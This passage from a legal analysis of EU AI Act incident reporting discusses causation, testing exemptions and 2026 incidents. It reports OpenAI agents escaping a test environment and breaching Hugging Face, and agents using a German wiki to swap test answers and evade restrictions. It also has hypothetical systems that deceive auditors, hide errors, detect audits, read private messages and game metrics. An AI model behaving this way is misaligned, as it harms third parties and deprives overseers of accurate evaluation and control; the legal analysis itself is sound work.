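The standard answer in tort law is to count each of two activities as a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time. This is the rule in the *Principles of European Tort Law*, non-binding rules that a group of scholars published in 2005. The Commission could add such a rule to the final guidance in one sentence. Even without it, the wording of Article 3(49) supports the same result, because it does not mention a but-for test, and in ordinary language a command that is enough to destroy a pump "leads to" its destruction. The case for following ordinary language is stronger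 here than in a damages claim, because two reports about one accident do little harm.

### Several AI systems acting on each other

Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft assumes "a simplistic one-on-one causality map", in which one system fails and one harm results. They want the Commission to recognise that unexpected behaviour can also arise when AI systems interact. They are partly right, as changing the numbers in a single example shows.

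The test does not require a serious incident to be caused by one AI system alone. For example, three AI systems from different firms could each shift 40 megawatts of electricity demand onto the same power line, which has 100 megawatts of spare capacity. The total of 120 megawatts would overload the line and destroy a substation that would take years to replace. If any one system were absent, the total would be 80 megawatts, which the line could carry. Each system is therefore a but-for cause, and paragraph 13 does not prevent all three providers from reporting the same event.

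If each system instead adds 60 megawatts, the total is 180, and removing one system still leaves 120, so the line fails anyway. None of the three is then a but-for cause, and on the strict test no provider has to report, although each system added more than before. The duty to report would return if the harm were defined "in its concrete form", because an overload of 180 megawatts destroys the substation faster than one of 120. But if a difference of seconds is enough, almost anything that affected the grid that day is also a cause. It would be better to ask whether the harm would have occurred without the three systems *together* and, if not, to treat each of them as having led to it.

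Most of the examples that Fernández Ashman and colleagues give face obstacles to reporting other than causation. In one, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other until prices rose without any explicit agreement. Setting fuel prices is not a high-risk use, and a higher price is not a listed outcome. The same goes for the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes. In another example, an attacker split a cyberattack into small, innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude, and they doubt that this would be clearly reportable under the draft. The obstacle there is that the draft doesn't cover general-purpose models. Causation is not in the way, since the attack in its concrete form would not have happened without the tasks taken together. Their example of falsified data that spreads through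 AI systems in a power grid and causes cascading outages is much closer to what Article 73 covers.

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, to include uses that may result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, a provider's monitoring after sale should analyse such interactions where relevant. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that another firm's agent was an outside event it had no reason to prepare for. It may still have trouble finding out what happened, because each firm at the substation can see from its own logs that it added 60 megawatts, but not that two others did the same.

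The problem does not arise where the law treats several agents as one system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems assess linked agents as a whole if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent reads CVs, a second scores them and a third writes the rejections, a fault in how they pass on information would then be a fault inside a single system. The Commission has applied this principle to classification but not to reporting. It would not cover the three systems on the power line, because their providers never meant them to work together.

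### A person who catches the error

The engineer caught the recruitment system's error in time, but an error caught late can be a serious incident even if the worst outcome is avoided. Under paragraph 15 of the Commission's draft, serious harm to health includes a longer stay in hospital, and also medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening illness or the impairment of a body function. Suppose an emergency triage system that is not a medical device ranks a woman with a ruptured appendix as low risk. A nurse notices two hours later, and surgeons operate at once and save her. If a correct ranking would have spared her part of the treatment or a week in hospital, the Commission would probably count that as serious harm even though she survived, and the provider would have to report it.

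Some near misses are therefore reportable, because preventing the worst outcome involved a lesser one that is also on the list. This applies to health because the Commission's definition of serious harm to health includes the rescue. The Commission has no equivalent definition for fundamental rights or property. If the operator at the waterworks saves the pumps by shutting off the supply for an hour, the disruption is reversible and so falls outside outcome (b).

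### Harm long after the deception

Neither the Act nor the draft sets a time limit between the event and the outcome. The recruitment system could give auditors its false answer in 2028, during a hiring freeze, and in 2031 reject its first applicants because of the hidden postcode weighting. The reporting period could not start before 2031, because there would be no serious incident until then.

The false answer is a but-for cause of those rejections only if a truthful one would have prevented them. If the auditors would probably have insisted on a correction had they known the truth, the applicants would probably not have lost out, and the "more probable" version is met. It is not met if these auditors ignored most of what they found. The provider cannot avoid the report by arguing about this, because the weighting caused the rejections whatever the auditors would have done. But whether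 the false answer was also a cause affects what the report has to explain, and whether the authority investigates only a bad weighting or also a system that misled its auditors.

Delay weakens the evidence. By 2031, logs from 2028 may be gone and the provider may have retrained the system several times. The "reasonable likelihood" standard helps authorities because they don't have to prove exactly which version of the system did what.

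A provider that discovered the false answer in 2029 and left the weighting in place would have had nothing to report under Article 73 at that time. Once the rejections occur, however, it will have less time to report than a provider that knew nothing. The 15 days are only an outer limit, and a company that has a two-year-old memo about the hidden weighting has little left to establish.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

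In paragraph 14, the Commission limits causation to cases in which someone uses the AI system "in accordance with its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Freshfields reads the "and" in the first quotation as "or", which must be right, since no use can be both intended and a misuse.

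This is a limit on responsibility more than on causation. If a farmer uses a recruitment system to choose which cows to slaughter, the system's output still causes the result, but the Commission does not think the system's provider should have to report it. That seems fair, and it fits the rest of the Act, under which providers must manage the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. But Article 3(49) contains no such limit. The nearest support is in Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which refers to serious incidents "resulting from the use" of AI systems but does not add that the use must be intended or foreseeable.

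The limit also gives providers some control over their own duty. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A firm could write in its manual that employers must never reject a candidate without reading the CV, then argue that an employer who rejected a candidate that way was using the system outside its intended purpose. That argument should usually fail, because busy employers predictably skip such steps, which makes skipping them foreseeable misuse. If the firm's advertising promises to cut the time spent on CVs, the intended purpose itself may include rejecting candidates without reading their CVs.

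The exclusion of user errors makes sense only if it is read narrowly, to cover harms that the user's mistake explains entirely. Most indirect causation involves someone relying on a wrong output when they arguably should not have. If every such lapse were an "unexpected error", the Commission's own example of the misled physician would no longer count as indirect causation. Article 14 of the Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on AI output, so the legislator clearly expected such lapses. Where a harm requires both a fault in the system and an unusual mistake by the user, each is a cause under the but-for test.

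Even then, paragraph 14 fits awkwardly with the duty's early-warning purpose. Authorities have most to learn from a misuse that nobody expected. Once it has happened and the provider knows about it, the next case is foreseeable and therefore reportable, so paragraph 14 delays the warning until at least the second injury.

Goal-directed conduct raises a different question because it may involve no misuse by anyone. Suppose a company uses an AI system to assign shifts, exactly as the manual describes, and the system also begins to read employees' private messages to predict who will resign. Paragraph 14 concerns how people *use* the system, and the company used it correctly, even if the provider argues that reading messages was never part of the intended purpose. Only the system's own conduct was unauthorised. If the provider could rely on paragraph 14 here, it would have less to report the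 further the system departed from its instructions.

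## Whether deception or goal pursuit is an "incident or malfunctioning"

A listed outcome caused by an AI system is a serious incident under Article 3(49) only if it results from "an incident or malfunctioning" of that system. The provider of the shift-planning system could admit that the system read employees' private messages and that this infringed data-protection law, but still argue that there is nothing to report because the system filled every shift and so nothing was wrong with it.

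### What the two words cover

The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". The Commission explains both in paragraphs 7 to 12 of its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, but its explanations, though broad, are not very well organized.

Paragraph 8 contains two accounts of "incident". The Commission first observes that other EU laws generally define incidents by their actual or potential negative consequences. That account doesn't fit Article 3(49), which lists the consequences separately. (The OECD does include harm in its definition of an incident, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful a "hazard".) The Commission then describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", which doesn't require any harm.

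This phrase resembles one in the Medical Device Regulation that the Commission quotes in a footnote. Under that regulation, an incident includes any malfunction or "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. A deviation, unlike a deterioration, need not be a change for the worse. The Commission may not have intended a difference in meaning, but the wording matters for systems that achieve their goal too well, because they can deviate without performing worse.

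Under paragraph 10, a system malfunctions if one of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires for every high-risk system. The stated performance must hold for both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

In paragraph 9, the Commission infers from the wording of Article 3(49) that a malfunction is not an incident, but in paragraph 11 it advises against a strict distinction. Providers don't need to decide which one occurred, since either satisfies the definition. Paragraph 12 gives four examples without separating incidents from malfunctions: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". The last has no lower limit, so read literally it covers a chatbot that suddenly replies in a different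 language.

### Hidden errors, unforeseen means and lies on instruction

A public authority might use an AI system to assess benefit claims. According to its technical documentation, the system gets up to 4% of claims wrong and marks every doubtful assessment for a caseworker to check. In use, it gets 3% wrong, but it has stopped marking doubtful assessments, and the monthly report it writes for the caseworkers lists no errors.

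Although the error rate is better than the provider promised, the concealment is still a malfunction on both tests, because the system doesn't do the marking that the provider documented and intended. If the documentation had not mentioned marking or reports, only the first test would remain. The provider surely intended the reports to be true, but an authority would find that intention harder to prove if nobody had written it down.

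Thin documentation therefore helps a provider that wants to deny a malfunction. Some documentation will get thinner because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets small and medium-sized companies, and now small mid-caps, supply the required elements in simplified form.

The shift-planning system is a harder case because it pursued the objective its provider set. Suppose the provider promised that the system would fill 98% of shifts, and it fills 99% by reading messages to work out who is about to resign. Its performance has not fallen below any documented figure, and it assigned shifts as intended. The provider can also argue that the product is meant to find its own means, because Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs and has some autonomy. This may well not be a malfunction under the Commission's two tests.

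It is still an incident, because nobody planned for the system to read messages and its behaviour was unexpected. A system's "characteristics of performance" include how it gets its results, so the provider could not rule out a deviation by arguing that the performance was excellent. The Commission's example of unexpected behaviour also does not require worse results.

The answer changes if the system meets its target but defeats the purpose of the product. An ambulance dispatch system told to minimise average waiting time could remove the slowest calls from the queue, which would lower the average but leave those callers without an ambulance. The intended purpose in the provider's manual and sales material would be to get ambulances to callers, so the system would have malfunctioned even though it optimised the number its engineers gave it.

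The word "unexpected" also leaves open when the behaviour must be unexpected. Once the provider of the shift-planning system knows about the message reading, it could leave the behaviour in place, describe it in the next version of the documentation, and argue that later cases are neither unexpected nor unplanned. That argument should fail because the same list in paragraph 12 includes misclassifications, and every provider of a classifier expects some of those, so being unexpected can't be a general requirement.

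In the third case, the deployer orders the deception. An employer configures a recruitment system to tell applicants over 50 that the job is no longer available, while still inviting younger applicants to interviews. Age discrimination in hiring infringes EU equal-treatment law, so the case clearly involves a listed outcome (leaving aside the Commission's threshold of scale), but the system did what the employer configured it to do.

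Whether this counts as unplanned depends on whose plan matters. The Digital Operational Resilience Act's definition, which Karathanasis includes in a table of definitions, covers events "unplanned by the financial entity", the entity with the duty to report. By analogy, the relevant plan under Article 73 is the provider's, and the provider never planned for its system to lie to older applicants.

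The better objection is that Article 3(49) requires an incident "of an AI system", and here the system worked while the employer broke the law. The Commission's exclusion of unexpected misuse supports this objection. If the provider promises in its documentation that the system will refuse discriminatory instructions, obeying one is a malfunction, at least where such instructions are foreseeable. Without such a promise, the employer's scheme may be neither a malfunction nor an incident.

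### Deception that the provider planned

The Commission's wording works worst when the provider built the deception in. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut emissions only then, as its programmers intended. If a high-risk AI system did something similar during audits, its behaviour would be planned and programmed, so it would not be an incident as paragraph 8 describes one. It would be a malfunction only if the provider had also misdescribed the system in its technical documentation. A dishonest provider would normally do that, but it is odd that the wording should cover the most deliberate deception only when the documentation is also false.

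The Commission doesn't seem to apply its own wording this strictly. Its possible serious incidents in paragraph 63 include an insurance tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises people's premiums, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. Both systems may be working as their designers intended. If these are serious incidents, a system can satisfy the first element by working as designed in a way that breaks the law.

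The OECD's definition supports this reading because it covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The final guidance should explicitly adopt the same approach and drop "not planned/programmed".

### Whether the system's own intent matters

Legally, it doesn't matter whether a system meant to deceive anyone. Article 3(49) doesn't require intent, and the only intention that counts in paragraph 10 is a human one. The benefits system has the same malfunction whether it omits its errors because of a faulty database query or because it learned to do so when caseworkers gave better ratings to reports without errors. The legislator used the language of purpose where it wanted to, as in Article 5, which bans certain "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

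This means providers don't have to determine whether a model knew that what it wrote was false, a question they could never settle. The cause still matters after a report, when the provider has to assess the risk and take corrective action. An engineer can fix a faulty query in an afternoon, but a model that has learned to hide errors may also do so in parts of the system that nobody has checked.

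Because the Commission's list includes even temporary downtime, very little deceptive conduct fails the first element. The recruitment system that gave auditors a false account of its ranking meets it easily. If the system has a feature for explaining its rankings, that feature did not perform as intended. If it has none, a fluent false explanation is at least unexpected behaviour. The case falls outside the reporting duty only because no listed outcome occurred. A provider's 15 days are therefore usually better spent on the other parts of the definition than on the word "malfunctioning".

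### Deception found before release

Companies often discover deceptive conduct in their own tests, but Article 2(8) excludes much of that testing from the Act. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25 extends this to product-oriented work, so the exemption covers companies developing commercial products as well as universities. If an unreleased recruitment system deceives its testers while ranking fictional CVs, Article 73 does not apply.

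The exemption ends when the provider puts the system into service, which may happen inside the company. Pistillo (2025) argues this in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His argument seems right for AI systems, because Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use in the Union". So a developer puts its unreleased recruitment system into service when its own staff in Paris start using it to hire people.

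But Article 73(1), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, applies to high-risk systems "placed on the Union market" and does not mention putting into service. On a literal reading, the Act covers the Paris hiring tool but the reporting duty does not. Pistillo offers an argument that could close this gap. Placing on the market means a first supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and the Commission's handbook on product rules describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. He admits that this argument strains the natural meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

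Article 73(9) provides a better argument for including the hiring tool. It limits what providers must report about certain systems "placed on the market or put into service", and the words "or put into service" would be pointless if systems that were only put into service were never reportable.

The Omnibus may have removed the market condition for developers that now report to the AI Office. Article 75(1a) covers "any serious incidents" and carries over paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73, but not paragraph 1, which contains the words "placed on the Union market". The legislator probably only wanted to change who receives the report, but the text as it stands has no market condition for these developers.

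Some researchers deliberately train models to deceive, to test whether auditors can detect it. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo would include these deliberately flawed models, borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which treats small-scale work under controlled conditions as scientific research. An ordinary commercial model does not qualify just because scientists also use it.

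### Tests on real people

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs such tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments that national authorities run. Karathanasis notes, citing Article 60(7), that providers must report serious incidents they identify during these tests. So if the unreleased recruitment system ranks real applicants in a pilot at one employer, and its hidden weighting excludes people by ethnicity, the provider cannot use the fact that it was only a test as a reason not to report.

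A false answer during the pilot is still not reportable without a listed outcome. Article 60 makes such outcomes less likely because one of its conditions is that people can reverse and disregard the system's output. An employer that runs the pilot alongside its normal hiring process and ignores the rankings may never reject anyone because of them.

The Omnibus widened real-world testing in two ways. Article 60, which used to cover only Annex III systems, now also covers products such as lifts and medical devices. A new Article 60a lets Member States allow similar tests of cars, aircraft and machinery, and carries over the duty to report in Article 60(7). A carmaker whose AI system injures someone during a national test may therefore have to report under the AI Act, even though Article 73 would not apply if the same system injured someone after the car went on sale. The postponed classification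 rules leave the same gap for all these tests as they do elsewhere.

### Where the incident occurred

Article 73(1) requires the report to go to the authorities of the Member States "where that incident occurred". This is hard to apply when the fault and its effects are in different countries. For example, a recruitment system might run in an Irish data centre and misrank Belgian applicants for a French employer. In a footnote to the draft, the Commission suggests that an event is a pure occurrence while an incident is its "concrete result", which implies that the incident did not occur in Ireland. But in Article 3(49) the incident comes *before* the outcome, which supports locating it there.

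According to Mondaq, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, tells providers in its guide on serious incidents that if their systems operate in several Member States, they should report to the authorities in every state concerned. Sending a copy to each authority is easier than working out where a ranking took place.

The wording leaves a more important gap when the effects are entirely outside the EU. If a triage system on sale in Europe contributes to deaths at a hospital in Brazil, the incident occurred in no Member State, so Article 73(1) designates no authority to receive a report. The Commission's fallback is the deployer's place of business, which is also in Brazil. Yet European hospitals may be running the same software with the same fault. Medical device law partly addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to report corrective action they take outside the EU if they also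 sell the device inside it.

Conversely, the Act can apply to a provider whose system was never "placed on the Union market". Article 2(1)(c) covers providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, a Swiss agency could rank applicants for a French client with software that nobody has ever sold in the EU, and the Act would apply to the provider. AESIA's guide, as Mondaq summarises it, uses a looser test that covers any system operating in the EU market, which might include the agency's software.

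Engineers running an internal evaluation in California may find that a system already on sale in Europe hides its errors. If the hidden errors have led to unlawful refusals in Lyon, the incident occurred in France, and the reporting period starts once the provider becomes aware of it, wherever its engineers work. If no customer has been affected yet, there is no outcome to report and no place where one occurred.

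### Which limits apply to general-purpose models

| Limit | High-risk system, national authority | High-risk system, AI Office | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for work before release, Article 2(8) | Applies | Applies | Applies, but disputed for models in development |
| Duty to report during real-world tests, Article 60 | Applies | Applies | No equivalent |
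| System "placed on the Union market", Article 73(1) | Applies | Not in Article 75(1a) | Not in Article 55, but the model must be on the EU market |
| Member State where the incident occurred, Article 73(1) | Applies | Not in Article 75(1a) | Not in Article 55 |

The exemption in Article 2(8) names AI models explicitly, so a company can invoke it for a model it has not released. The exemption is weaker if an earlier version is already on the market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model. A new version from the same run that deliberately fails its malware tests would then be part of a model already on the market, and the company could not describe the evaluation as work before release.

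With a model from a fresh training run, the company has a better, though incomplete, case. Pistillo points out that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers development before a model goes on the market, at least as the Code of Practice describes it. Article 52 also requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows that a model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk, which can be months before release. The Act therefore imposes some duties on companies with unreleased models, so Article 2(8) cannot be read entirely literally. But neither the duty to assess and mitigate nor Article 52 mentions incidents, and the wording of the exemption supports a company that stays silent about a model it has never released or used.

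Use inside the company can end that protection. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo relies on this to argue that the Act covers most internal use of powerful models, since staff can't do much with a model without some surrounding software. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, provided that nobody's rights are affected. He mentions this exception in a footnote, and it deserves more weight. It covers a model that summarises staff meetings, but probably not one that writes the code for the company's next product.

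Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty by place. If a model on sale in Europe causes a death in Ohio, the provider has no Member State to identify and can report directly to the AI Office. The provider could object that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so an accident confined to the United States is outside the AI Office's remit. That objection is weak if the accident resulted from a flaw in the model itself, because European customers are using the same weights.

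## How the definition was applied to the agent incidents of 2026

Three episodes from 2026 involve agents built on OpenAI's models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person guiding each one.) Agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and others used a German website, DseWiki, as a message board from May to July. Outside researchers also allege that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Article 73 does not apply until December 2027, so any duty to report these events came from Article 55(1)(c), which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

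### What happened and what damage is documented

The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released, could carry out cyberattacks. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, OpenAI had switched off the mechanisms that normally stop its models from taking high-risk actions, to find the upper limit of their abilities. The models left their restricted environment and got into Hugging Face's systems.

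Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Its chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

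Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and damage to parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that serve its users. It is less clear what the models took, and two entries in the OECD's public AI incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, differ on this. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that no customer data was stolen, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists "data exfiltration" and four other affected platforms. Both can be right if the models copied data that did not belong to customers. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* also reports that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

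DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, had been dormant. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July, or nearly 280 a day, and attributed them to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The newspaper ABC Color reports that the agents stored results there, passed each other links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or to exploit security flaws in the site. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages, a figure that may measure something other than edits.

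OpenAI admits that its agents used wiki-type sites as improvised message boards but disputes some of the researchers' interpretations, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

Even the basic facts of the RubyGems incident are in dispute. Independent researchers published their allegations on 11 September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports both accounts and does not suggest that any such attempt succeeded.

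### The listed outcomes, event by event

The last row of this table is a category the Commission added for general-purpose models in its July 2025 guidelines. It is not in Article 3(49).

| Outcome | Hugging Face | DseWiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | No | No | No |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, because Hugging Face contained the attack | No | No disruption reported |
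| (c) Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Arguable, if the models accessed personal data | No evidence | No evidence |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Weak | Weak | No damage reported |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (guidelines only) | Very probably | Doubtful | Only if an attempt succeeded |

Hugging Face might count as critical infrastructure, because the Act takes its definition of the term from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers systems necessary for an essential service and lists cloud computing among its sectors. But the disruption must also be irreversible, and nobody has reported any lasting loss of service. The OECD's monitor labels the event an incident because the attack compromised infrastructure. This label doesn't show that the disruption was irreversible, since the OECD requires that only for a *serious* incident.

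Harm to property is also a weak basis for classifying the incidents as serious. Investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers can be expensive, but the servers work again afterwards, so the damage would not be serious under the test in the European Commission's draft guidance.

That leaves the fundamental-rights outcome. If the models read account records or staff details, they accessed personal data, and someone may have infringed the GDPR. It is not obvious who:

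- Hugging Face must keep personal data appropriately secure. But in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate.
- OpenAI would need a legal basis for collecting the data if it was the controller, meaning the party that decides why and how to process it. OpenAI can answer that it never decided to collect anything from Hugging Face.

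The second argument is more promising, because a company that lets software carry out a task on its own can hardly deny responsibility for every step the software chooses. But this argument depends on what data the models read, and without that information outcome (c) is only arguable.

The Commission's additional category, serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", fits the incident much better than the four outcomes listed in the Act, provided that it covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. If it does, OpenAI had to report the incident even if it met none of those four outcomes. A provider that relied on the Act alone would have a decent case for not reporting.

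DseWiki is different because editing a page that anyone can edit isn't a break-in. Somebody may have to clean up 4,584 pages, which would take about 150 hours at two minutes a page. That is a nuisance for whoever runs a small site, but wikis normally keep earlier versions of their pages, and it is doubtful whether data is property. Swapping answers to test questions is deceptive because it gives evaluators a false picture of what each agent can do, but it doesn't infringe anyone's fundamental rights.

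The attempts to exploit flaws in the wiki could be a cybersecurity breach if they succeeded and did serious damage. Otherwise they are at most near misses. One could also argue that the agents breached OpenAI's *own* security by communicating through an outside site, and that this was "related to the model". But the Commission's examples are cyberattacks and copied model weights, and breaking the rules of a test is not much like either.

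Even taken together, the agents' 14,666 edits in the DseWiki case produced no listed outcome. With each agent making about five small edits, it looks like the kind of case that Fernández Ashman and colleagues had in mind. A rule on adding agents' actions together would matter if the edits had, for example, exposed thousands of people's data a little at a time.

In the RubyGems case, unlike the other two, it is uncertain whether the alleged conduct happened. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempts, but that statement is only as reliable as its search of its own logs. The "reasonable likelihood" standard doesn't resolve this, because it concerns only causes, and Article 55 doesn't contain it. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no incident to classify, and if the researchers' account is right, the attempts were near misses at most unless one succeeded. A successful attack on a registry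 could be grave, because other companies build its packages into their own software.

### Whether a failed test is still a test

All of this assumes that the Act applied to the models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack likely falls outside the reporting regime, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If he is right, the damage at Hugging Face would not make the attack reportable.

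Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained environment. The OpenAI incident fits the Act's definition of real-world testing badly. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies, and OpenAI did not intend to run such a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

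In October, a Commission official took a different approach, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened" with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which reported the statement in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, wrote that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

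The official's rule makes sense as policy because it lets companies test dangerous abilities in private but removes the exemption when outsiders bear the consequences. However, Article 2(8) depends on whether a model is on the market, not on whether it has affected the market. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and an escaped model has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission would do better to argue that Article 2(8) exempts a testing activity, and that breaking into a stranger's servers was not part of the activity OpenAI had planned. A court might accept this argument, though the text does not say where an activity ends.

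A simpler answer is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already a released product available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out. A test of a model already on sale is not a test "prior to" its release. OpenAI's best reply is that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, as The Next Web reports the company said.

Whether that reply works depends on causation. If the attack would have failed without GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model was a but-for cause, even though the unreleased model did more. If the unreleased model would have broken in the same way without it, OpenAI could argue that only an exempt model led to the breach. OpenAI blamed a combination of the two, which makes it more plausible that the released model was a but-for cause. The Commission would also treat the two as one model if they came from the same main training run.

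Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly said whether the agents in the wiki case ran on released models, so the exemption could apply there too. It may never be needed, however, because no listed outcome is apparent.

### Reportable by luck

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The second claim is easier to defend. For the first to hold, the testing exemption must not apply and, on the wording of Article 3(49) alone, the incident must have led to one of the listed outcomes.

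The facts of the Hugging Face case happened to fit the law. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the attack would have been the same for Hugging Face, but the Commission would have lost its simplest argument against applying the exclusion in Article 2(8). If Hugging Face's defences had held, OpenAI would have learned just as much about what its models would try to do, but the models would have breached nothing. In both cases the duty would weaken or disappear for reasons that have little to do with how the models behaved.

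DseWiki and RubyGems were real incidents of the second kind. Thousands of agents used someone else's website for seven weeks to help each other through tests, and on the ordinary reading of Article 3(49), their provider did not have to report this to anyone. This supports Bastians and Herbosch's worry about what comes next, though it does not make them right about Hugging Face.

Küsters is among the critics of the first half, as is Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The same event can also be reportable in one jurisdiction but not in another. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

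### What OpenAI filed

On 23 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification about the Hugging Face incident, according to Swissinfo. On 31 July, shortly after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying the companies informed the Commission "bilaterally", so the legal form of that first contact is unclear.

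The accounts of DseWiki conflict. On 7 September, reporters asked Regnier about the wiki. He said that the Commission was fully aware of the incident, then added that "we have indeed received an incident report". He would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web (citing Reuters) and Benin Web TV both took him to mean a report about the wiki, which is the natural reading of his answer to that question.

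Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the German wiki one. A Commission spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that there was no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI.

Euractiv is probably right about the wiki. In his published remarks, Regnier does not name the incident that the report covers. The Commission already had a notification about Hugging Face from July, and he may have mentioned that one when asked about the other. Euractiv also links its statement about the wiki to its earlier article on the Commission's warning, which Regnier gave on 7 September, that incident reports are not a "tick-box". So the conflicting accounts probably come from the same briefing, and Euractiv had more time to check what he meant. However, the spokesperson's confirmation to Euractiv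 covers only RubyGems.

The other possibility is that OpenAI filed a second report in early September, when the researchers published their findings. The Commission could easily clarify which happened, but it does not appear to have done so by the end of November.

Whether the wiki incident counted as a serious incident also affects when OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters as cited by The Next Web. If it was a serious incident, a report in September would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to report "without undue delay". Otherwise, OpenAI could choose when to report it.

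### What the Commission has done since

The Commission has not published a view on whether any of the three events was a serious incident, but it has asked for more information. According to ABC Color, Regnier confirmed on 1 September that the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. On 9 October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models.

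She then told a conference in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". Euronews reported the same day, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin had not verified this independently. It is unclear whether the requests to the two companies were part of the wider round or came on top of it.

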